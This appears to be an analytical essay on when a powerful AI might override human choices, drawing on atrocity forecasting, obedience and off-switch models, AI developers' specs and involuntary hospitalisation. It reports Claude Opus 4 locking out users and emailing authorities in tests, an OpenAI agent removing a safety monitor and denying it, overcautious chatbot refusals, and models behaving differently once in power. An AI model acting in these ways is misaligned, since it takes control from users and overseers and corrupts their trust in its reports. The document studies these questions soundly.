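The Early Warning Project, run by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, has ranked countries by their risk of a new mass killing every year since 2014. It defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 civilians in their own country within a year because the victims belong to a particular group.

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) in effect looks for countries that resemble past ones shortly before a mass killing began. Researchers give a statistical model more than 30 facts about each country, such as population, recent battle deaths and restrictions on political parties. An algorithm searches data going back to 1960 and keeps only the facts that best predicted mass killings. The researchers then apply the resulting formula to the latest data to estimate each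 country's risk over two years.

To test the model, the researchers fitted it to earlier years and compared its forecasts with what happened in the years that followed. About two-thirds of the countries that had a new mass killing were among the 30 the model ranked highest. Picking 30 of the 168 countries at random would have included about 18% of them. But only about two countries a year have a new mass killing, so in a typical year 28 or 29 of the 30 highest-ranked countries won't have one.

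Few countries come near the thresholds in the formula. In the 2024–25 assessment, only four had a risk above 10%. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that the next assessment ranked India fourth, with a 7.5% chance of a mass killing by the end of 2026. In the earlier illustration, even an AI that gave self-government no weight would wait until the risk was 9%. The project's researchers want governments to use the ranking to decide which countries to study more closely, not as a reason to invade.

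The model would also be slow to reflect trouble in the region. It leaves out hostile speech because the available data are not good enough, and the 2024–25 forecasts used data from 2023. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing*, a summary of the 2025–26 assessment, lists discrimination and unequal civil liberties among the variables, so compulsory registration might raise the region's estimated risk about a year later. An AI that read the region's newspapers every morning should detect trouble sooner.

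### Why most alarms about rare events are wrong

Even an excellent detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 20,000 places (1.5%) are heading for an atrocity in a year. A detector that catches 90% of them but also raises the alarm in 5% of the other places would give 270 correct alarms and 985 false ones.

| The detector | Atrocities it catches | Mistaken alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
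|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, mistaken about 5% of safe places | 270 | 985 | 22% |
| Catches 100%, mistaken about 5% of safe places | 300 | 985 | 23% |
| Catches 90%, mistaken about 1% of safe places | 270 | 197 | 58% |

An AI with the 27% threshold from earlier should not override human choices because of an alarm from either of the first two detectors, but it could act on an alarm from the last. Catching every atrocity would barely change the share of alarms that are true, because nearly all the mistakes come from the 19,700 safe places. Developers who want an AI to meet a threshold should therefore care more about avoiding false alarms in safe places than about catching every atrocity.

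The same detector is much more useful once other evidence has narrowed the search. If 30% of places with militias like the region's go on to have a massacre, 89% of the detector's alarms in such places would be correct, even if it still wrongly flagged 5% of the safe ones. This holds only if the detector relies on evidence other than the militias, such as intercepted orders. Otherwise the AI counts the same evidence twice. Even an alarm that is 22% likely to be true can justify a milder response, such as offering buses.

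### How well AI systems forecast

The best AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best people do. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Giving every event a 50% chance would score 50, and being always certain and always right would score 100. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the best specialised systems score 68.8 and a typical superforecaster 68.9.

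Results from contests on the forecasting platform Metaculus are similar. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, which could easily be chance. The professionals had led by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025.

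Some of these results concern armed conflict, because ForecastBench includes questions that a program generates from data series such as ACLED, a database of political violence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranks 17 AI entries above the superforecasters on the generated questions overall. The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment. It also thinks AI may have an advantage on such questions, because they reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar things have happened. An AI predicting a region's first massacre would have much less data to look up.

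Specialised conflict models predict the worst wars fairly well. PRIO (2025), a peace research institute in Oslo, says the machine-learning system it develops with Uppsala University correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of ten in 2023. Predicting these is easier than predicting a new massacre, because a country with a terrible war one year often has one the next.

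General-purpose language models from 2024 forecast conflict badly when they were given little information. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o a country's name and a month, and asked whether deaths from fighting would rise by more than 30%. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage relative to their level of violence. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed every escalation there. A simple statistical formula that used recent violence, but not the country's identity, beat both models overall. When Nemkova added recent counts of violent events to the prompts, the models' overall scores fell.

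Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, got better results from Llama by giving it detailed evidence and having it name what it was unsure about. Each kind of uncertainty triggered a different check, such as comparing sources that disagreed. Across 310 cases from five countries, the share of escalations it caught rose from 39% to 68%. But the published scores imply that only about 26% of its warnings were right, up from 22%, compared with the 21% of all cases in which violence escalated. Most of the improvement came from warning more often. Today's systems are far stronger than either of these models, but anyone proposing to let an AI override a government should ask how many of its warnings are right as well as how many escalations it catches.

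### Treating a value as a mistake

An AI might foresee every result of a choice and still not understand why somebody made it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically. A person orders a robot to do something, and the robot can obey or do something else. The robot's goal is to bring about the outcome the person would like best, but only the person knows what that is. The robot has to work it out from the person's orders, some of which are mistakes.

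In the model, each action has several features, which might be its speed, cost and safety. The person gives each feature a weight, and the value of an action is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. The person usually orders the best action, but not always. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to

*e*^(value / *β*),

where *β* measures how erratic the person is. When *β* is close to zero, the person almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large the orders are nearly random. If *β* is 2 and one of two actions is better by 2 units, the person orders the better one 73% of the time.

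Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, a robot never does worse than one that always obeys if it makes the best possible use of a person's orders to estimate what they want. It does better whenever the person isn't perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best by the person's own standards. Disobeying an erratic person eventually brings a larger gain, although the robot takes longer to learn what that person wants.

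This result supports overriding people for their own good, but it assumes that the robot's model includes the features that matter and no others. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of these features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed every order. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

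An AI whose model of welfare is missing a feature treats good orders as errors when it can't explain them. Suppose the model includes lifespan, pain and money but not religion. A patient accepts painkillers and surgery but refuses blood transfusions for religious reasons. The patient's other choices look sensible to the AI, so it concludes that the refusal is a mistake. But random mistakes would be scattered across many decisions, and this patient's apparent mistakes all concern blood, so the AI should suspect that its model has left something out. Passing a capacity test would show that the patient can weigh the information, but not how much weight religion should have.

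Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing features. One common method of estimating the weights makes a robot agree with nearly any reasonable first order, because the robot has no earlier orders to compare it with. The robot can therefore obey for a trial period and count how many of the orders it would have disagreed with if each had been the first. If the count is high, its model is probably incomplete and it should go on obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

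The model also ignores whether the person ordered an action, which matters a great deal in a reserved domain. A robot's reward depends only on what it does, so disobedience doesn't in itself lower the reward, and *A* is zero in the formula for overrides. If people value making their own decisions, as most do, then every robot in the paper is missing a feature. A robot that included it would disobey less, even if it understood everything else about the person.

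Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. Research on the problem continues with *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for ethical disobedience by robots that cites their paper. Researchers also use a related model, the off-switch game, to study when a robot would let people switch it off.

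Current language models are trained on a great deal of writing about religion, so they are unlikely to overlook the reason for refusing blood. They are more likely to give that reason the wrong weight, which they can correct if they treat the patient's own choices as evidence. But a language model has no list of ten features that someone could check for omissions, so a value that few people have written about could still be missing without anyone noticing.

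An AI can make the same error in a rescue. Some members of the region's minority may prefer to stay near their parents' graves, even at some risk, rather than start again elsewhere. An AI that counted only lives saved would count moving them as a benefit to them.

### When stepping in makes things worse

Doctors in the United States hospitalise people against their will about 1.2 million times a year because they think mental illness has made these patients dangerous to themselves or others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) studies whether this prevents the harm doctors fear, using records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. An emergency doctor there can have a patient held for up to five days, and a court can extend the stay.

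Doctors tend to hospitalise the sickest patients, so comparing hospitalised patients with those who went home would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues instead used the fact that some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others, and that patients are matched with doctors almost at random.

Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 similar patients. The first hospitalises 900 of them and the second 500. Both would hospitalise the 500 clearest cases but not the 100 mildest, so those patients fare about the same whichever doctor they see. Any difference between the two groups must come from the 400 patients in between. If the first doctor's group has four more deaths, hospitalisation has raised the risk of death among those 400 by one percentage point.

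In their *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for “A Danger to Self and Others”*, Emanuel and colleagues estimate that about 43% of the people doctors evaluated were judgement calls of this kind. For these patients, hospitalisation made things worse in the three months after the evaluation:

- The risk of dying by suicide or overdose rose by 1.0 percentage point, from a base of 1.1%.
- The risk of a violent crime charge rose by 2.6 percentage points, from a base of 3.3%.

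Hospitalising 1,000 such patients would therefore mean about ten more deaths and 26 more people charged with a violent crime. One likely reason is that hospitalisation disrupts people's lives. More than half of the people in the study had been employed in the year before. Among the judgement-call patients, earnings fell after hospitalisation, and more of those who had not recently used a homeless shelter ended up in one. Emanuel and colleagues found no meaningful increase in outpatient care or in taking prescribed medicine that might have made up for this.

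The study can't show whether hospitalisation helps in clear cases. If every doctor would hospitalise a man who has just tried to jump from a bridge, there are no similar patients who went home to compare him with. Hospitalisation may save many such people. The results also cover only adults under 65 having their first evaluation in one county.

In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts the method's assumptions that patients are randomly assigned to doctors and that doctors affect what happens to patients only by deciding whether to hospitalise them. The second doubt is important because if doctors who hospitalise readily also listen or explain less, their patients may do worse for those reasons, and the study would wrongly attribute this to hospitalisation.

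If the findings are right, hospitalisation raised the risk it was meant to lower, so *H*, the harm averted, was negative for these patients. The formula's assumption that an override works can therefore fail badly, and being more certain that a patient is in danger would not help. The findings don't apply directly to a capable patient who refuses a cure, since mental illness may have left some of these patients unable to decide. But they do concern trained, well-intentioned people acting under a law written to prevent this harm.

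Of every 100 borderline patients who go to hospital, about one dies who would have lived if they had not gone, often weeks after leaving. A doctor would hardly notice this pattern. Finding it took records from hospitals, courts, coroners and employers.

### Which errors greater intelligence removes

Greater intelligence helps most with facts, but it can't remove chance. Whether a massacre begins on a particular day may depend on whether one commander loses his nerve. The best forecasters on ForecastBench still score closer to a coin toss than to perfection, and nobody knows how much of the remaining gap a better forecaster could close.

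Better forecasts also need better information. A massacre usually takes some planning, so an AI that read every private message in the region would raise far fewer false alarms. But people would lose much of their privacy before any override, even in peaceful places where the AI never acts. A powerful forecaster may also affect what it predicts. Harford cites the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who points out that nobody can be certain where a person will be tomorrow without forcing them to go there. If the AI announces that the region is close to a massacre, the militias may back down, or the minority may buy guns and frighten its neighbours.

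An AI can often find out what people value by asking them, and a more intelligent AI would ask better questions and understand the answers better. But some people haven't decided what they value, and even the most intelligent AI couldn't discover a preference they haven't formed yet. For example, a patient may want both to live longer and to stop being a burden, and may not know which matters more until the moment of choosing.

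Errors about an intervention's effects may last longest, because understanding those effects usually requires seeing the intervention tried. Countries that haven't accepted a certain human rights protocol have a higher risk of mass killing, but the Early Warning Project warns that persuading them to sign wouldn't necessarily prevent one. A model can therefore identify high-risk countries without showing how to reduce the risk. There are also only about two new mass killings a year to learn from, and each intervention differs from the last.

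A highly consistent AI might even make these effects harder to learn. Emanuel and colleagues could measure the effects of hospitalisation only because doctors disagreed about similar patients. If one AI replaced all the doctors and treated similar patients alike, there would be no comparable patients who went home, and a harmful rule could last for decades. The AI could choose at random which patients to detain and compare outcomes, but Emanuel and colleagues consider such an experiment unethical. Randomly choosing which patients to invite to a new voluntary service would be more acceptable, but it wouldn't show the effects of force.

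### Choosing the cases that look best

An AI whose estimates are right on average can still overestimate the good its overrides will do. It overrides when it estimates that the benefit is high. Some of those estimates are high because the benefit is large, and others because the AI overestimated it.

Suppose an AI considers 1,000 decisions. Overriding the human choice would produce a net gain of 30 units in 100 of them and a net loss of 10 units in the other 900. The AI's estimate of this effect is correct half the time, 20 units too high a quarter of the time, and 20 units too low the rest of the time. With these invented numbers, an override looks worthwhile in the following cases.

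| Estimated gain | Decisions where an override really helps | Decisions where it really does harm | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| 30 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| 10 | 25 | 225 | −6 |

If the AI overrides all 325 of these decisions, it expects to gain 5,250 units but actually gains 750. If it acts only when it estimates a benefit of at least 30 units, it overrides 75 decisions and gains 2,250 units, three times as much. A small estimated benefit is therefore a poor reason to override a decision when most overrides with similar estimates do harm.

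Forecasting contests have a similar problem, because if enough people enter, some will look brilliant by luck. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, examined ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets, where entrants can see the market's own forecast. It found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026 had beaten the market, once the calculation allowed for that many tests. An AI that monitors every decision in a region likewise has many more chances to find an override that wrongly looks good than a doctor or judge who sees only a few decisions.

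A careful AI could correct for this by requiring a larger estimated benefit before it acts. But it would need to know how often overrides help and how large its errors usually are. It can't correct for errors it doesn't know about, and those errors may produce the cases where an override looks most beneficial. For example, an AI with no notion of religion would see a forced blood transfusion for a patient whose faith forbids it as adding decades of life with almost no harm, and may rank that override above any other in the hospital.

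A second assessor who doesn't know the AI's estimate would help. Suppose the AI still acts on every estimate of 30 or more, but asks for a second opinion when the estimate is 10. If the second assessor is just as error-prone but makes different mistakes, it will support an override in all 25 of those cases where an override would help, and in only about 56 of the 225 where it would do harm. The total gain rises to about 2,440 units, and the AI no longer misses any of the 100 decisions where an override helps. Another copy of the same AI would be little use as the second assessor, because it would probably leave out religion too.

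## What current AI systems are told to do, and what they do

No AI system today can suspend an assembly or hold a patient down, but models face smaller versions of the dilemma every day. For example, a user may ask for help with something dangerous, or an AI agent with an email account may find signs of fraud in its company's files. AI developers have written thresholds for such cases, and researchers have begun to test whether models follow them.

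Anthropic published its rules for Claude in January 2026 in a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have, and lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic uses the text in training. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the company stresses that it explains its reasons thoroughly.

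OpenAI relies more on ranked rules. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), "root" rules come from the company and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other instructions rank next, followed by those of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. The company revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the new version is organised: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally the same. He also thinks the contrast with Anthropic has widened, because OpenAI still writes rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character.

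### Four thresholds on paper

| Situation | What Anthropic asks of Claude | What OpenAI asks of GPT |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes a risky choice | Weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy, and usually favour autonomy if the activity is legal and endangers only them | Raise what the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them |
| Someone's life is in danger | Give basic safety information or point to emergency services, even if the business using Claude has forbidden the topic | Try to prevent imminent harm without judging the person or overstepping (2025 wording) |
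| A request would harm other people | Weigh the likely harm against the benefit, and never help with a few catastrophic acts | Never facilitate severe harms such as genocide, persecution or mass surveillance |
| The model disagrees with the people it works for | Object or decline to take part, but don't report them to outsiders without permission | Voice the disagreement, and support oversight, correction and shutdown |

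OpenAI and Anthropic treat risky choices similarly. OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse". In its example, a user is about to send an angry email. GPT may suggest that the user will regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of the user's later opinion as "a decision the user has already made". This instruction applies the earlier objection to hypothetical consent. Anthropic warns Claude against lecturing people who haven't asked for moral advice.

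Under either set of rules, a model should explain the illness to the patient, perhaps argue for treatment, and then accept the refusal. But a refusal of treatment can look like a suicidal statement. A patient who writes "I have decided to let this kill me" after months of thought needs a different answer from a healthy person who writes the same words at three in the morning. A model that gives both of them a crisis line number doesn't force treatment on the patient, but it treats a considered refusal as a suicidal statement.

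In the region, both companies' models should refuse to help with the register. OpenAI explicitly lists persecution as a severe harm, and Mowshowitz reports that the list did not change in October. The models may do little more than refuse. Anthropic distinguishes between Claude causing harm and Claude acting unasked to prevent it, and tightly limits the second. For example, Claude must never help with a biological attack, but that rule doesn't require it to stop every attack by any means available. Claude can therefore obey all such rules at once by declining to act, as Nozick's sheriff could. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models to do nothing when two root rules conflict.

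In October, OpenAI moved its rule about controlling the side effects of a task from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly waive it. This might matter to the minority, because if the regional assembly were the user, it could tell the model to ignore side effects, and the minority would have to rely on the remaining root rules. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although he reports Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

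Anthropic and OpenAI give different reasons for keeping models from acting on their own initiative. Anthropic accepts that an AI might in principle be right to report severe wrongdoing to outsiders once it had tried everything else. For now it wants Claude to rule this out, because Claude's judgement isn't reliable enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. OpenAI's main reason is that a model undermines people's agency when it substitutes its judgement for theirs, even if it judges well.

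The difference hardly affects today's models, but it would matter for the powerful AI in the dilemma. In the formula, Anthropic's reasons concern false alarms, so they weaken as the AI's judgement improves. OpenAI's reason concerns *A*, the harm to self-government, which better judgement doesn't reduce. Anthropic may have a reason of that kind too, since Amodei has said that people should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security.

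OpenAI also tells GPT not to evade a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task or acting indirectly. The rules for any domain reserved to humans would need a similar clause, because otherwise an AI forbidden to suspend a legislature could persuade a general to do it.

### When a user may be suicidal or violent

Deployed chatbots come closest to overriding anyone when a user seems likely to die or to kill someone. The mildest response is to keep talking and offer a crisis line number. Since August 2025 some Claude models have been able to end conversations with persistently abusive users, but according to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, Claude doesn't do this if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others.

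In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users seemed to be planning to hurt other people, its software sent their conversations to a small team of human reviewers, who could ban the account. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company might tell the police. At the time, it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, citing users' privacy. Whether OpenAI would consider involving the police therefore depended on who would be hurt, much as in Mill's harm principle.

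OpenAI set a lower threshold for teenagers. Under the parental controls it introduced in September 2025, trained staff reviewed possible signs of self-harm and would alert a parent if the teenager seemed to be in acute distress. The company was also working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a life was in danger and it couldn't reach a parent. It acknowledged that some alerts would be false alarms but thought it better to send them anyway. OpenAI also has its models urge teenagers at imminent risk to contact emergency services or a crisis line themselves. The company has kept changing these arrangements, and its *Safety* page lists a community safety report and new protections for teenagers on 30 October 2026.

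In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

A hypothetical detector shows why a company can't have staff review every alarm. Suppose it catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 1.1 million correct alarms a week and eight million false ones, so only 12% would be correct. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. If the company called the police about each one, officers would visit millions of people who had been writing a crime novel or describing a bad day. Calling the police therefore requires stronger evidence than giving a user a crisis line number, which, like the offer of buses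 in the region, can be done on weak evidence.

Critics have attacked chatbot companies for doing too little. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If that is right, the chatbot failed even to give safe advice, well before there was any question of calling the police.

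Chatbots that are too protective can also leave people worse off. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) object to chatbots that refuse every conversation about self-harm or drop all warmth from their answers. They cite research in which companion chatbots eased the suicidal thoughts of some students who had nobody else to talk to. Refusing to talk doesn't give these users a human friend, and some will move to chatbots with no safeguards, where nobody sees what happens to them.

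Special rules for vulnerable groups have other faults. Xu and colleagues point out that a person who was coping in January may not be coping in March, after a diagnosis, a divorce or the loss of a job. Rules based on group membership miss that person and restrict group members who are in no danger. The label also becomes an excuse for ignoring what those members say they need. Xu and colleagues would have a chatbot add protection in response to what is happening in the conversation, such as a threat to someone's safety or growing dependence on the chatbot, and drop it when the situation passes. English law similarly assesses a person's capacity to make a particular decision at a particular time. Xu and colleagues still treat age as a reason for extra care, because some risks to children never show up in what a child writes.

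Assessing users by signs such as growing dependence, rather than by age alone, would reduce crude errors, but the chatbot would have to follow months of private conversation instead of checking one fact. Someone who wants to discuss dark thoughts without being assessed may reasonably prefer a rule based on age.

### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

In May 2025 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how the model behaved in tests. In some tests, the model found evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, had tools such as a command line or email, and had instructions to take initiative or act boldly. It sometimes responded by locking users out of computer systems or emailing journalists and the police. In one test it found what looked like faked safety data from a drug trial and wrote to American regulators.

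Without tools, the model could only have objected. The instruction to act boldly matters more, because a model that contacts a regulator after being told to act boldly is partly following instructions. The tests are therefore weak evidence that the model would override people unprompted. They are better evidence that one vague sentence from whoever sets up an AI can make it much more willing to override people, perhaps more than that person intended.

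Anthropic thought such reports might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. That danger is serious in a real company because, unlike in a staged test, there may be an innocent explanation in a folder the model never opened. Anyone who knew that the model reported fraud could also plant forged documents to make it report a rival. The constitution's later rule against unauthorised reporting avoids these false alarms, but it also keeps the model silent when the drug data really are fake and nobody inside the company will listen.

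An AI could do better than either rule if it had an authorised place to take its concerns. The company might name an outside auditor that its AI systems may contact, and the auditor could open the other folders before anyone called the police. Contacting the auditor wouldn't be an override, since people would have agreed to it in advance.

### Users who hand over their own decisions

A model can also make people's decisions without overriding anyone, because they ask it to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, using a tool that groups and summarises conversations so that researchers don't have to read what individual users wrote.

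On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example of a plan to clear a forest, an AI might mislead someone about whether the forest contains endangered species, pressure them into caring less about the forest, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count unless people need it to see the world accurately or live by their values, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars and uses satellite navigation isn't disempowered. Taking advice doesn't count in itself either.

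Transcripts rarely show whether a user's values changed, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which would be around 5,000 conversations in the sample. The risk of disempowerment was greatest in conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and health.

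In some examples, users gave up decisions that nobody was trying to take from them. People asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its words unchanged, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude also advised them on how many hours to wait before replying. Others asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "you know better than me". A few who had sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

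In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers so that developers can train an AI to give better ones. Although it had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score. A company that trains its models on such scores could therefore produce an AI that runs people's lives because users keep rewarding it for doing so.

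High ratings don't prove that people are being harmed, since some may sincerely want to leave certain decisions to someone else. But the ratings do make users' approval a poor test of whether a model respects a reserved domain. Mitelut and colleagues' simulations of slow influence raised a similar worry about people's goals, but these conversations involved real users. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why, because different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

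In the patient's case, this suggests a danger that the rules against paternalism barely address. A patient who has asked Claude what to do about everything for two years may ask it whether to accept the treatment, and do whatever it answers. Claude could help the patient think instead of choosing for them, as both companies would prefer, but that may be no help to a patient who has lost the habit of deciding.

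### How far a written rule governs behaviour

Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its new Spec (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how closely models follow their developers' published rules. They split each company's rules into separate statements, had an AI write test questions for each one, and kept 20 questions per statement. Models then answered the questions, and AI judges decided whether each answer obeyed the statement. When each company's own model did the judging, Anthropic's models obeyed Anthropic's rules 82% of the time and OpenAI's obeyed OpenAI's 76% of the time. Google's models, tested on an older set of rules, obeyed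 them 64% of the time.

The researchers chose questions that would draw out both compliant and non-compliant answers, so these scores don't measure how often models break rules in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and today's are much more capable. The results on individual rules are more useful than the averages. Claude models, for example, obeyed other rules well but did badly on OpenAI's rule that refusals should be brief and never preachy. Many of their refusals were long and included remarks that a user could take as judgemental.

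Most models also scored badly on OpenAI's rule about imminent harm. OpenAI wanted its models to try to prevent the harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test, the judges marked the models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which might have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording and the judges' literal reading of it, and think the answers followed its spirit.

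For a chatbot, following the spirit is clearly better here, and OpenAI now tells GPT to respect both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. A reserved domain is harder. If the AI may reinterpret its promise to leave decisions to people whenever it thinks this is for their own good, they have only a permission that the AI can withdraw. The people who write such a limit therefore have to specify the exceptions they want and tell the AI to follow the letter in every other case, even when doing so seems foolish.

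Even an AI with a very high score would pose a large risk if it governed a region. Suppose it respects the limit in 99.9% of decisions and breaches are independent. If it makes 1,000 decisions a year, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. This breach rate is more serious in a governing AI than in a chatbot, where one broken rule in 1,000 conversations may annoy one user, because an AI that suspends an assembly once a year has taken over the region.

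The breaches are also unlikely to be independent. An AI might respect the limit in 999 votes about roads and festivals, where it has little reason to interfere, and break it in the one vote that it thinks will lead to a massacre. It would still score 99.9%, even though it broke the limit in the only case that tested it. To find out whether a written limit governs behaviour, researchers have to look at cases in which the model has a strong moral reason to break it and the means to do so. The Opus 4 tests met both conditions, so they are more relevant to the dilemma than any average score.

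Greater intelligence should remove mistakes that come from a model misreading its rules. It is less clear that intelligence would help when the model understands a rule but cares more about something else. A very capable model may also realise that a test scenario is staged. Nobody can test an AI by giving it a real region and a real militia, so it could behave well in every test and differently once it had power. OpenAI tries to limit this in the new Spec with a root rule that GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since the direct effects matter at least as much.

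Any count of breaches also leaves out those that nobody noticed. Constantin reports that, a week before publishing the new Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If nobody had noticed, the removal would not have been counted.

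## Whether limits on intervention hold over time

An AI could respect its limit in every case and still, thirty years later, be overriding decisions that nobody expected it to touch. This would happen through threshold drift, a gradual change in what triggers an override that nobody decided on. The threshold may drift because the AI gets better at prediction, learns more about the people it serves or gets used to a safer world. It may also drift because people change their behaviour when the AI is there.

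### Acting earlier because it is gentler

Stopping a massacre takes force, but preventing one years ahead may take very little. This is a good argument for acting early, but an AI that follows it could go from intervening only against atrocities to controlling whatever causes them.

Suppose 1,000 regions suffer high unemployment, and 20 of them will go through every stage from hostile speech to killing if nobody interferes. Others will go through some of the stages and then stop. At each stage, the AI could use the gentlest measure that would prevent the killing. The amounts of harm in the table are invented. A massacre does 100 units of harm, and if the AI waits for the killing to start, it will be too late to prevent 40 of them.

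| When the AI acts | What it does | Cost of a false alarm (*E*) | Cost to self-government (*A*) | Overrides | Overrides where no massacre was coming | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | Moves money in the budget towards jobs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 980 | 1,702 |
| Hostile speech begins | Cuts the broadcasters' audience | 1 | 2 | 200 | 180 | 1,420 |
| The assembly votes for registration | Disables the register | 3 | 6 | 80 | 60 | 1,340 |
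| Militias form | Disarms them | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1,000 |
| The killing starts | Disarms them | 10 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 740 |

The AI does the most good by intervening at the earliest stage, which means rewriting 1,000 budgets, 980 of them in regions that would never have had a massacre. People wanted a threshold for intervention partly so that an assembly could pass a wasteful budget without interference, but the AI now has a reason to treat that budget as an early stage of mass murder. Its values and its view of how bad a massacre is are the same as before, and the only change is that it can predict further ahead.

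The table also understates the loss, because it counts only one small measure in each region. A massacre has many causes, and the AI might adjust 100 of them, with a loss of 0.2 units each. Simple addition gives a total loss of 20 units, the same as for disarming a militia. But people whose schools, newspapers, land prices and budgets all follow the AI's plan have lost far more control than people who find that the militia's rifles don't work.

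An AI that may never force a blood transfusion on an adult could steer a teenager away from the religion that forbids it. The teenager would then accept a transfusion as an adult. The AI would never have overridden a refusal, and the rule against doing so would still appear intact.

An AI can help early without overriding anyone. It could publish an unemployment forecast, or offer the region a loan that the assembly is free to turn down. The problem is measures that people can't refuse or don't notice, and a limit only on force doesn't cover most of these.

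### Deferring until there is nothing left to learn

People could require the AI to announce each override and let them veto it. Whether the AI would accept the veto depends on how much it thinks it still has to learn from them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

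If the person always chooses correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than acting. Waiting is better when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person will stop the action only if it is bad. The robot has no reason to resist being switched off, since being switched off would show that the action was a mistake.

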